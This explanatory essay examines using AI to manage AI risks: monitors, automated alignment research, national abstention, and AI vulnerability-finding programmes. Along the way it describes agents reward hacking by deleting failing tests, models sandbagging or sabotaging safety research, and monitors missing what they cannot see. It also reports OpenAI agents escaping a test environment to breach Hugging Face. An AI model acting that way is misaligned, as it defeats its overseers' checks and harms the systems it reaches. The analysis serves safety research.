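# Using AI to manage the risks of AI: defensive uses, the case against national abstention, and whether AI can oversee AI

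## What does it mean to use AI defensively?

Defensive use of artificial intelligence (AI) means using AI to prevent, detect or repair harm, including harm caused by other AI systems. The harm may come from a criminal who uses an AI model to break into a bank, a model that takes an action its owner didn't request, or a job market that changes faster than people can retrain. *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI* (Bomey and Sabin, 2026) reported that, by September 2026, executives and researchers saw more AI as the surest remedy for a series of security failures involving AI. Some of those executives sell AI for this purpose, so their confidence alone is weak evidence.

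This argument is often accompanied by a second, that a country that stays away from AI will fall behind the others and lack the means to protect itself. People tend to confuse the two arguments. They also confuse using AI with building the most capable AI or racing to build it first, although one can favour using AI while opposing any race.

### Models and agents in late 2026

Most of the systems at issue are large language models, programs that learn patterns from enormous amounts of text, computer code and images and then produce text or code on request. Training a model takes a great deal of computing power ("compute"), but running a trained copy takes far less. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the models that qualify change quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three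 big American developers, within a ten-day period that month.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to work through a task in many steps. Shivam's *AI in 2026* gives the example of booking a flight. A chatbot can explain how to do it, while an agent can search for flights, compare the options, fill in the passenger's details and complete the booking once the passenger approves.

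By late 2026, AI agents could do a good deal of skilled work, but their performance was uneven. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, describes using Anthropic's models and five microphones to locate a mysterious beep in a room full of boxes to within about 40 centimetres. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its agents, working alone, succeeded at research tasks that take a human two to four hours. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, but it varied a lot with the work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Agents' judgment lags further behind. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities.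 One task was to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks badly overstate the length of task an agent can handle in practice.

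The pace of progress in AI capabilities matters as much as their current level. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up AI research. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.) Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80% of the speed-up could come from using AI in the research itself. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

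Agents made the arguments about defence urgent because an agent's bad step may do its damage before anyone reads the log, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does nothing until a person acts on it. Agents also take far more steps than people can read. Bomey and Sabin reported that researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI, while the public had heard of dozens. One of those was the July 2026 breach of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents that had escaped a testing environment.

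### Four examples of defensive use

One defensive use of AI is finding and fixing security flaws. For example, a hospital might run billing software that nobody has inspected for years. A model could read the code, find a place where an outsider could insert a command, and draft a repair for the hospital's engineers to test before they install it. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, sells a service that finds flaws and recommends fixes in this way. But an intruder can run the same search on the same code. A technology's offence-defence balance describes whether it helps attackers or defenders more, and it isn't guaranteed to favour defenders.

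Monitoring is different because the possible source of harm is another AI system. An AI monitor is an AI system that reads another system's actions or reasoning and flags problems. Suppose a software company tells an agent to make a program pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests that fail. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. A monitor could flag the deletion to an engineer. Monitors often read the agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers or acts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts monitoring among the jobs that AI already does.

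Whether such a monitor is worth having depends on its false-positive rate and on monitorability, as well as on how much it catches. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1%, a million harmless actions produce 10,000 false alarms that somebody has to check. Monitorability is how well one can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. If the deletion of the tests never appears in the log or in the reasoning, even a very good monitor has no evidence of it.

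Safety researchers typically use AI to sort and check material. Much of their research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A researcher studying how often a model only pretends to go along with its training might have thousands of transcripts to search. A second model can pick out the likely cases, so that the researcher only has to read a few dozen. This works as long as the researcher can still recognise the behaviour. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a weaker overseer, human or machine, reliably judge a stronger AI system, which is much harder.

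Economic adjustment is the least dramatic of the four. It involves no attacker, and AI helps to repair harm that has already happened. For example, a bookkeeper loses her job because her firm's new software does most of it. An employment office uses a model to compare her experience with the vacancies in her region, and finds that one short course would qualify her for a job in payroll.

### Where the idea comes from

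The idea is older than these systems. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He reached this idea by considering the limits of bans. If a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or large factories, he argued, some country or company will probably develop it even if it is banned. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but if the banned technology is a machine that copies itself in the wild, a single violation could end humanity. People can still influence the order in which technologies arrive, so that vaccines, for example, come before new biological weapons. Bostrom also made a version of the national argument. He wrote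 that an advance that helps attack and defence equally is neutral, unless a responsible country makes it and so extends its lead over potential enemies.

OpenAI applied the principle by planning for AI to do the protective work itself. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), it promised a new team 20% of the compute it had secured to date, and gave the team four years to work out how to steer AI much smarter than people. The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and OpenAI could then run many copies of it.

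Later that year Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added the political condition that protective technology should not require people to hand more power to a central authority. He called the programme d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". *d/acc* (2025) restates the programme and justifies the condition on the grounds that the central authority is often the source of the risk.

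Three further writings applied the idea specifically to AI. The policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *Reasons that AI Can Help with AI Governance* that, because running a model costs so much less than training one, many copies of older models can check each new one. Carlsmith, who calls his version "AI for AI safety", described two feedback loops, one in which AI speeds up the growth of AI capabilities and another in which it speeds up the work that keeps those capabilities safe. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, proposed developing particular protective tools sooner, since even a small gain in time could put a defence in place before the danger it addresses.

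All of these proposals face a criticism that Buterin heard from AI safety researchers and found more compelling than any other. If strong AI is only about three years away, there may be no time to build the defences, so somebody would have to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up the good kind. The case for defensive use therefore raises the question of restraint, where the terms are used less precisely.

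### What "abstaining" can mean

When someone warns that a country cannot afford to abstain from AI, the warning could refer to any of four policies.

| Policy | What stops | What can go on |
|---|---|---|
| Not using AI | Firms and public bodies at home running AI systems | AI use abroad, with its effects at home |
| Not building frontier models | Domestic training of the most capable models | Buying, renting or adapting foreign models |
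| Slowing down | Part of the improvement in frontier models | Use of existing models, and some improvement |
| Temporary halt | Training of more capable models, for a limited time | Use of existing models, if the halt leaves enough compute |

"Abstention" properly covers the first two rows, deciding not to use AI or deciding not to build frontier models, and it helps to specify which one is meant. Slowing down, or pacing, means deliberately limiting how fast frontier models improve while existing models stay in use.

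A country of six million people, with no company that could pay for a frontier model, might decide not to build one but still use AI. Its port authority could rent an American model to look for flaws in its software. A university could adapt an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download, for the national language. It could also try distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The country's diplomats could argue for an agreement to slow frontier development, and be willing to sign up to a one-year halt if the large powers did. The country can reject non-use and accept the other three policies (not building frontier models, slowing their development and pausing it) without contradicting itself. Another country could do the reverse, training frontier models at full speed while keeping them out of its courts and ministries.

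The effect of a halt on existing AI systems depends on its design. The simplest kind stops new training and leaves existing models running. Buterin prefers to begin with legal liability, but if that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. In one version, industrial AI chips would work only with fresh signatures each week from three international bodies, and nobody could authorise one device without authorising all the others. A cut that large would give people time to prepare, but since the same chips can train models and run them, it would also remove much of the capacity for defensive use.

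Most of the writers above do not treat restraint and defensive use as competing options, and Carlsmith wants both. A government that accepts the case for using AI still needs a separate argument for building frontier models, and another for racing to build them first.

### The three claims

The case for using AI to manage the risks of AI contains three claims: that AI can reduce the risks it creates, that a country that abstains from AI will fall behind, and that AI can oversee AI. The first could well be true even if the other two are false.

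The claim that AI can be used defensively requires only that some use of AI lowers some risk, and Brundage claims only that the amount of help is "more than zero". He also warns against the slogan that good people with AI will always beat bad people with AI, which assumes a favourable offence-defence balance and enough resources on the right side. He points out that ventilation may matter more against a very contagious engineered virus than any amount of AI work on vaccines. So even a clear success for defensive use would leave open whether AI makes the world safer on balance.

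The claim about countries can fail because a country can benefit from defensive work done elsewhere. If a model in California finds a flaw in a widely used web server and the server's maintainers fix it, every country that installs the update is safer, including one that keeps AI out of its government. A country can get more protection by renting foreign models without building its own, but it then depends on its suppliers. In June 2026 the United States placed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a few days after its release, and as Willison recalls, users did not get it back until 1 July. How much a country loses by abstaining therefore depends on what it abstains from, how much protection it gets from abroad anyway, and how reliable its suppliers are.

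Oversight can also fail when engineers cannot check the monitor's work. The hospital's engineers did not have to trust the model that found the flaw, because they could test the repair. But when a monitor reports nothing, engineers have no such test to tell them whether nothing happened or the monitor missed something. The model being examined may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability in a test. Or the monitor and the agent may have learned from much the same data and have the same blind spot, in which case adding a second monitor of the same kind helps little. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together for the same reason.

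If AI oversight turned out to be unreliable, we would lose the defensive uses that depend on it, and Carlsmith's safety loop would be much weaker. The hospital could still use a model to look for flaws, as long as its engineers kept testing every repair themselves.

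## Why might AI help contain the risks that AI creates?

AI already does part of the work of improving AI. As that part grows, the engineers who make models more capable gain a very large AI workforce. The case for defensive use is that the people responsible for keeping those models safe will need one too. People disagree about whether AI can do the safety work before it becomes too dangerous to use, and whether companies will give it enough of that work.

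### Two feedback loops

Carlsmith distinguishes a developer's capability frontier, the most capable AI it has built so far, from its safety range, which extends up to the most capable AI it could safely use. If the frontier moves beyond the safety range, the developer may lose control of the AI it has built.

Three "security factors" help keep AI capabilities within the range that developers can handle safely. Safety progress widens that range. Developers use risk evaluation to judge how close they are to its limit. Capability restraint, which includes slowing down and temporary halts, keeps capabilities from advancing when they shouldn't.

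AI labour feeds both of Carlsmith's loops. In the capabilities loop, it makes the most advanced AI more capable. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely improve the three security factors. People can then safely use a more capable system, which improves the factors further. AI could design and run tests for dangerous abilities, or forecast what the next model will be able to do. Forecasting suits AI well because people can eventually check the forecasts against what happened. AI could also support restraint by helping rivals negotiate a deal or helping design chips that let inspectors check compliance.

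The safety loop is meant either to outpace the capabilities loop or to restrain it. Restraint has a drawback, which Carlsmith mentions only in a footnote. If developers stop building more capable AI, safety researchers don't get more capable AI to help them either, so the safety loop also stalls.

By late 2026 both loops had started. The speed-up in AI research that METR estimated at Anthropic is evidence of the capabilities loop. According to a 2026 statement reprinted by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories included chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It is uncertain how far the loop could run, because training a model takes months and experiments use a lot of compute. Forethought's *How should we navigate explosive AI progress?* considers both bottlenecks and concludes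 that workarounds could still allow a runaway loop.

The evidence for the safety loop is thinner. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents had found ways to train models out of common failures such as deception, and that the best of these methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. The result is real, but the task had a clear score, which much safety work lacks.

### Why people working alone would fall behind

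Carlsmith's follow-up essay, *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, calls human researchers "slow, and scarce". To see why that matters, suppose, using invented numbers, that the frontier stands at 0, the safety range ends at 2, and each year of human work raises both by 1. The developer then stays safe indefinitely.

Now suppose AI labour doubles the frontier's step each year, from 1 to 2 to 4, while the safety researchers work unaided. After two years the frontier is at 3 and the range ends at 4. After three years the frontier is at 7 and the range ends at 5. A longer head start would only have delayed the point at which the frontier passed the end of the range. If AI speeds up the safety work equally, the range ends at 9 after three years and the developer is still inside it. Without that speedup, the developer has to stop at 5 and wait for the safety researchers to extend the range.

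The risks might be contained without AI's help if alignment is easy enough for a small number of people to solve quickly, if AI progress turns out to be slow, or if governments agree on a long worldwide halt. Carlsmith thinks it unwise to rely on any of these, and he particularly worries that a long halt would be hard to achieve. He therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who would leave AI labour out of safety work.

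This argument is weakest in assuming that AI will speed up alignment and capabilities research at about the same time. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong gives a reason to doubt this. A company can measure progress in capabilities by its revenue, but progress in alignment depends on human judgment, which may be faulty. A company can also try again after failing to make AI more capable, but it may not be able to after failing to align it. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, however hard people work on alignment.

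In the invented example, a one-year delay is enough to change the outcome. If the safety researchers' yearly steps are 1, 1 and 2, their range ends at 6 after three years, while the frontier is at 7.

In *Why I don't believe Superalignment will work*, Simon Lermen expects this order of events and notes that AI already helps with chip design and generating training data. One reader replied that his point could equally be a reason to start automating alignment research as soon as possible. That reply is fair if effort can close the gap, but not if the gap comes from the nature of the work.

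### The sweet spot

Carlsmith hopes for an "AI for AI safety sweet spot", a period when AI is very useful for safety but not yet able to take over. Frontier models would be capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if people can get them to do the work. They would also have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place.

The second condition means that people can partly choose how wide the sweet spot is. A model that could copy itself out of a badly secured data centre may be unable to leave a well-secured one, so better security lets people work safely with a more capable model. AI labour can help provide that security. The sweet spot may also differ from task to task, since helping two governments negotiate might take less capability than doing alignment research.

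If developers can only slow down for a limited time, a good time to do it would be the sweet spot, when models are capable enough to help substantially with safety but not capable enough to disempower people. If developers slow down earlier, they have weaker models to help them, and if they slow down later, they have to rely on the good intentions of models that could disempower people. But Carlsmith doubts that the total time available for slowing down is fixed. An early halt might make a later one easier by giving governments practice and getting inspection systems built. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards dangerous capabilities while promising to stop at the last moment.

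Relying on the sweet spot could fail in three ways. It may not exist, because any AI capable of helping this much could also disempower humanity despite the countermeasures. It may be too brief, with capabilities advancing so fast that developers pass through it before they can do much. Or it may last long enough, but people may be unable to get useful work out of the models, either because they can't tell good safety research from bad or because the models sabotage it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, argues that even models with no intention to sabotage could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments.

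The models of late 2026 probably meet the second condition more clearly than the first. They find flaws and sort transcripts, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, which falls short of a radical improvement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came nowhere near disempowering humanity, but they did escape from an environment meant to contain them, and the sweet spot depends on countermeasures of that kind.

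To build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, a developer will probably have to leave the sweet spot eventually. It then enters what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI could disempower humanity and people rely on it to choose not to. Limiting what AI can do is no longer enough there, and people need to have shaped its motivations. Carlsmith's essay describes ways that AI already helps with alignment, but by one reader's count, all but one or two of them restrict what AI can do, which would not be enough in the spicy zone.

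*OpenAI launches superalignment taskforce*, a 2023 commentary, raised a related worry about using each model to align the next. It compared the process to a game of telephone, in which errors pass down the line.

### Many old models, one new one

A very large number of AI systems could help contain these risks because, as Brundage pointed out, the compute used to train one new model can run a great many copies of an older one.

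Suppose a developer trains a new model for 100 days on a cluster that performs 10²⁰ useful operations a second. That comes to about 10²⁷ operations. The older model needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations to process one token, which is a word or part of a word. A copy that processes 50 tokens a second therefore uses 10¹³ operations a second, and the cluster has room for ten million copies. (All these figures are illustrative, and limits such as memory would reduce the number of copies.)

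The developer now gives 1% of the cluster to examining the new model. That is enough to run 100,000 copies of the old one, which together process about 430 billion tokens a day. If it takes 20,000 tokens to examine one transcript of the new model at work, the copies can examine more than 21 million transcripts a day. A person who spent ten minutes on each could examine about 50 a day.

Brundage suggests that the developer could also use the compute to run an existing model thousands or millions of times to look for signs of a problem in a new one. He also suggests training an older model specifically to detect deception, so that it might catch a newer model that is more capable overall.

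But the new model also takes little compute to run. Brundage acknowledges that the same compute could run an unsafe model at large scale as soon as its training ends. Suppose the new model needs ten times as many operations per token as the old one, and the developer runs it on the rest of the cluster.

| Share of cluster for examination | Copies of the old model | Copies of the new model | Old copies per new copy |
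|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 990,000 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 5,000,000 | 500,000 | 10 |

The old copies' advantage is greatest before release, when the developer can run as few copies of the new model as it likes. Once the new model is in general use, the advantage depends on how much compute goes to examining it. If the share is 1%, each old copy has to watch about ten new ones.

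This is why Brundage makes his argument conditional on a sizable fraction of the world's compute going to this kind of work, and not just to homework and advertisements. He doesn't know how to ensure that and would like to see more work on it. OpenAI made roughly this kind of commitment when it promised 20% of its compute to its former superalignment team, though the promise covered research and not the routine examination of new models. Running more copies of the old model also doesn't help with a flaw that it can't recognise, since all 100,000 copies will miss it.

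### Getting the protection first

Building protective AI tools even a few months sooner may determine whether the protection or the danger comes first, because AI can become much more capable in that time when it is improving quickly. Forethought accepts that companies will eventually build most valuable AI tools anyway, and that nobody is likely to bring an important one forward by decades.

Screening orders for synthetic DNA is meant to stop anyone from assembling a new pandemic virus. Suppose AI able to design such a virus will arrive in 20 months, and the screening system in 22. Finishing the system three months sooner would eliminate the two months of exposure. If the system had been due in 40 months, the same speed-up would still leave 17 months of exposure. A small speed-up therefore helps most when the two dates are already close, but it's hard to know in advance when they are.

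Forethought puts the most promising tools into three groups:

- Epistemic tools help people to see what is coming and judge what to do about it. They include AI for forecasting and fact-checking, and for hard philosophical questions where a mistake could be disastrous.
- Coordination tools help groups to reach and keep agreements. An AI could search for a deal that suits both sides, or inspect a weapons site without leaking what it saw there.
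- Risk-targeted tools deal with a particular danger. Examples include automated safety research, better information security and systems that detect dangerous pathogens.

Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small clique seize and keep power. A tool that makes promises believable also makes threats believable, which would be useful for extortion.

People can make a tool available sooner by collecting examples of good work to train it on, designing a test that developers can use to improve it, or persuading a company to reserve compute for it. Sometimes the main obstacle is a poor interface or the lack of a name that public bodies trust, rather than the AI itself.

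Another advantage of protective AI tools is that anyone who wants one sooner can usually build it without anyone else's consent. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) contrasts this with slowing a technology down, which requires wide agreement because if one developer abandons a dangerous project, another can take it up. The advantage applies much less to using tools than to building them. A tool for verifying a treaty doesn't protect anybody until the parties agree to its use. Developers also don't need consent to speed up dangerous capabilities.

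Forethought also considers whether the effort would be wasted, since companies might have built the tools anyway or the next generation of models might make them obsolete. It recommends building tools that the market neglects and making investments that outlast a particular model, such as good datasets. Another worry is that better tools would speed up AI as a whole. Forethought thinks this effect is probably tiny for a negotiation tool, which has little to do with making AI more capable. But automating safety research could also advance capabilities research, and that risk has to be weighed against the benefit.

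### Is an AI that can help already too dangerous?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, rejects most of this plan. According to an early 2024 account quoted by Carlsmith, its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, believed that people at their current level of intelligence shouldn't attempt technical alignment. They thought humanity should first make people smarter, perhaps by running human minds as software, and then leave alignment to those smarter people. That would take a long time, so it would probably require a long worldwide halt.

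Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that the alignment problem has a minimum difficulty, and that failing on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. According to Lermen, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI can usefully do some interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside a model. But they think that only a superhuman AI could do all the alignment work, and that such an AI would already be too dangerous to trust.

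Connor Leahy and colleagues, whom Carlsmith also quotes, call this an "ordering error", because people need alignment before they can safely use AI to achieve it. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* adds that companies with this plan are admitting they can't solve the problem themselves. They don't know how hard it is, and they intend to rely on a method that nobody has used.

Carlsmith replies that people could aim first for an AI that does alignment research safely and as well as the best human experts, rather than going from today's models to superintelligence in one step. Building that AI is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could do the latter unaided could build the research AI first and have its help with the rest of the work.

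This is a good answer to anyone who thinks ordinary people could solve alignment with enough time, but not to MIRI's leaders, who doubt it. Carlsmith grants that if MIRI's leaders are right, the options are to enhance people before building superintelligence or never to build it. He thinks AI could still help in that case by producing evidence of the danger, which might persuade governments to act.

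He also replies that no single AI has to do anything decisive. Thousands of modest contributions from many systems could add up to a large improvement, and each would require much less capability than solving the whole problem would. The objection that the AI would itself be dangerous is therefore weak when applied to sorting transcripts or repairing software, but much stronger when applied to the final stage, in which AI does the research that people can't.

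How much this matters depends on whether enough human-level labour can solve alignment. Lermen compares the problem to an excavation in which labour can clear the sand, but he expects bedrock underneath, meaning questions that need insights beyond human ability. No amount of human-level AI labour would answer those. If he is right, the safety loop would speed up the early work and then stall, while the capabilities loop continued. Nobody knows whether he is right, and that uncertainty strengthens the case for restraint alongside the use of AI.

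### Whose safety range?

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made a different criticism in comments on Carlsmith's essay. He said its categories describe well what people say about AI safety, but not necessarily how real systems will behave. He would have asked how the plan might fail, rather than what the main "objections" were, as Carlsmith did.

He was also doubtful about the safety range, because it could mean what a company could safely deploy if it did everything right, or what it can safely deploy given how disorganized it actually is. These might be very different. Each developer also has its own frontier and safety range, and humanity's survival depends on all of them.

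Carlsmith agreed that he might be too anchored in the existing debate, and that it is generally better to talk about failures than objections. But he asked which substantive consideration he had missed. He said he had named several of these complications in an earlier essay and had left them out to keep the model simple.

That is a reasonable defence of a simple model, but the result depends on the number of developers. In the invented example, a careful company could stop at 5, where its safety range ends. If a rival's safety range ends at 3 and it builds a model at 7, the first company's caution doesn't prevent the disaster. The first company's safety work protects everyone only if the rival adopts its methods or the rest of the world is secure enough to withstand the rival's model. Otherwise, somebody has to restrain the rival.

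### Does the idea excuse racing?

Lermen suspects that the plan may mainly give companies a story to tell worried people. A company that promises to have AI solve alignment at some unspecified time can keep building more capable models today. He also expects most companies to use any sweet spot to speed up capabilities.

Carlsmith agrees that the idea could be used as an excuse for dangerous development. He would judge the idea separately from its misuse and look for other ways to limit the misuse. He is right to separate the two, since a good plan doesn't become a bad one because somebody cites it dishonestly, but he doesn't say what those other ways are.

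Brundage's condition suggests a test. An outsider can ask a company what share of its compute it spends on safety work and what finding would make it stop development. A company that can answer neither question is claiming that AI will help contain the risks without supporting that claim.

The argument also doesn't justify going faster. The faster capabilities advance, the less time developers spend in the sweet spot, when Carlsmith thinks AI could help most. He says restraint remains extremely important even if AI can do alignment research. When he answers the objection that his idea distracts from restraint, he claims only that the idea deserves a substantial share of the effort.

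Even sincere companies risk becoming complacent. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that handing research over to AI might seem to go well at first and leave little margin if it suddenly failed. Carlsmith shares this concern and says that people still have a great deal to do, especially before the handover, and need a detailed account of how to hand the work over responsibly.

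## Where has AI helped defenders so far, and what holds it back?

The best evidence that AI can help defenders comes from computer security, where engineers can usually check whether a flaw is real and whether a repair works. By late 2026, AI was finding serious flaws in widely used software faster than people could repair them, so most of the debate had shifted from finding flaws to fixing them.

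### A contest with planted flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the most careful public test so far, a two-year contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws, without human help, in open-source software (whose code anyone can read and reuse). According to *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), the organisers planted 63 flaws in real programs, and wrote most of them for the contest so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for language models, and the final ran for about 143 hours.

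A system earned up to two points for demonstrating a flaw and up to six for a repair that removed the flaw and kept the program working. Late answers earned less, and a system lost part of its score if it submitted too many wrong ones, which discouraged guessing.

The systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37% and repaired 25%. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems repaired 12. All these totals combine the results of seven systems, so a buyer of any one of them should expect less.

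DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, and noted that companies pay outsiders from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars for reporting a flaw. This comparison makes the AI systems look too cheap. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that the $152 covers any successful submission, even a judgment on whether someone else's warning was valid. The seven teams spent $359,000 altogether, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw they repaired. That overstates the cost of a repair, because the teams duplicated one another's work and also spent money finding flaws that nobody fixed. The true cost is somewhere between the two figures.

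The quality of the repairs is a bigger worry. Zhang and colleagues ran two simpler AI repair tools on the same planted flaws. Experts then read the repairs that had passed every automatic test and judged 38% of one tool's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. The more accurate finalists still got 16–21% of their repairs wrong. Some repairs stopped a crash without removing its cause, and another made an image library draw the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. The two tools ran on models from 2025, and newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the hospital engineers who test a model's repair before installing it would be wise to read it too.

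Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams' scores to systems that broke down. Two strong systems began to do worse partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks. A team with ordinary techniques and a system that kept running could have finished in the top three. This is encouraging for defenders, since engineers know how to work on reliability. DARPA then paid the finalists to try their systems on important software outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reported that they had found 83 flaws there by March 2026.

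### Early access in 2026

Companies that build frontier models have since tried to give defenders a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to about 50 organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, claims that the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Anthropic model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

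These are company claims, but outsiders have checked some of them. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and security firms examined most of a sample of 1,752 findings the model had rated as serious. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, had a worse experience. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he had confirmed six as minor. Curl is only one project, and it is heavily inspected. But Anthropic had also begun sending unchecked reports in bulk to maintainers who asked for them, which leaves the maintainers to sort good reports from bad.

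The number of repairs is in dispute. Anthropic (2026) reported on its public dashboard that by 2 November it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of repairs for 629 of the flaws. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck found only 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. VulnCheck had noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the dashboard showed 421 repairs but the ledger listed only 202. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had complained in June about how little Anthropic would disclose. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

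On Anthropic's own figures, only 12% of the 5,087 flaws that maintainers have heard about have a known repair. Garrity compares the 217 repairs with the nearly 38,000 findings that Anthropic claims, which unfairly makes the programme look almost useless. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these "candidates" as suspicions that nobody has yet checked, so it makes more sense to count only the flaws that maintainers have heard about.

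OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, reaches more organisations. *Daybreak* (2026) claims that OpenAI's scanning tool covered more than 30,000 codebases between March and June, that people marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and that automatic checks classed over 500,000 as fixed. OpenAI doesn't break the findings down by severity, so a trivial one may count as much as a dangerous one, and the totals can't be compared with Anthropic's.

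Both companies have to decide whom to trust, because the safeguards that stop criminals also stop defenders. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's standard model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 1.5% of a test set of advanced security requests, while a version for vetted specialists completed 95%. Frontier models had frequently refused requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

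Hugging Face ran into the same problem when it investigated the July breach by OpenAI's agents. The guardrails on American models hindered its work, so it turned to a Chinese model instead, Bomey and Sabin reported. Vetting may work well for a bank that applies in advance, but it doesn't help a victim who needs the model immediately. Price is another barrier, which OpenAI has tried to lower with $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for local governments, community banks and other essential services.

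### Who gains more from the same skill?

A defender who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to use it both have to find it and understand what it allows. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, uses simulations of multi-step attacks, called "cyber ranges", to measure how well models can use this skill to attack. By Anthropic's account, the institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its ranges. The simulations can't establish how often a model would succeed against a real company with staff watching its network. But the result means that a model good enough to test a company's defences thoroughly can also carry out a long attack. In June, Anthropic knew of no developer with safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

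The offence-defence balance therefore depends heavily on what each side can do with similar models. Defenders have three advantages:

- A company can let a model read its private source code, which outsiders usually don't have. This doesn't help open-source projects, whose code is open to attackers too.
- Early access gives defenders time to find flaws before attackers have an equally good model. The head start is short, though. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months.
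- Owners can change their systems. They can repair a flaw, put a second barrier behind it, or rewrite an old program in a language that rules out whole families of mistakes.

An attacker can choose where to strike and may need only one weak point, while a defender has to protect them all. otto.barten and Martin (2025) call this the "many-to-one" problem in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*. They add that defenders must obey the law. A security firm that knows of a flaw in a stranger's server can't simply go in and repair it, even though a criminal can exploit it. Their essay is about far more powerful AI that might try to seize control, but both points already apply to ordinary crime.

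Well-designed software has several layers of defense, so one flaw is not always enough for an attacker. OpenAI's cyber model found a serious flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. An attacker would generally need a second flaw to get past the barrier around that part, and the model found one. Layers still make an attack harder, but they are less useful against a model that can search for several flaws and combine them.

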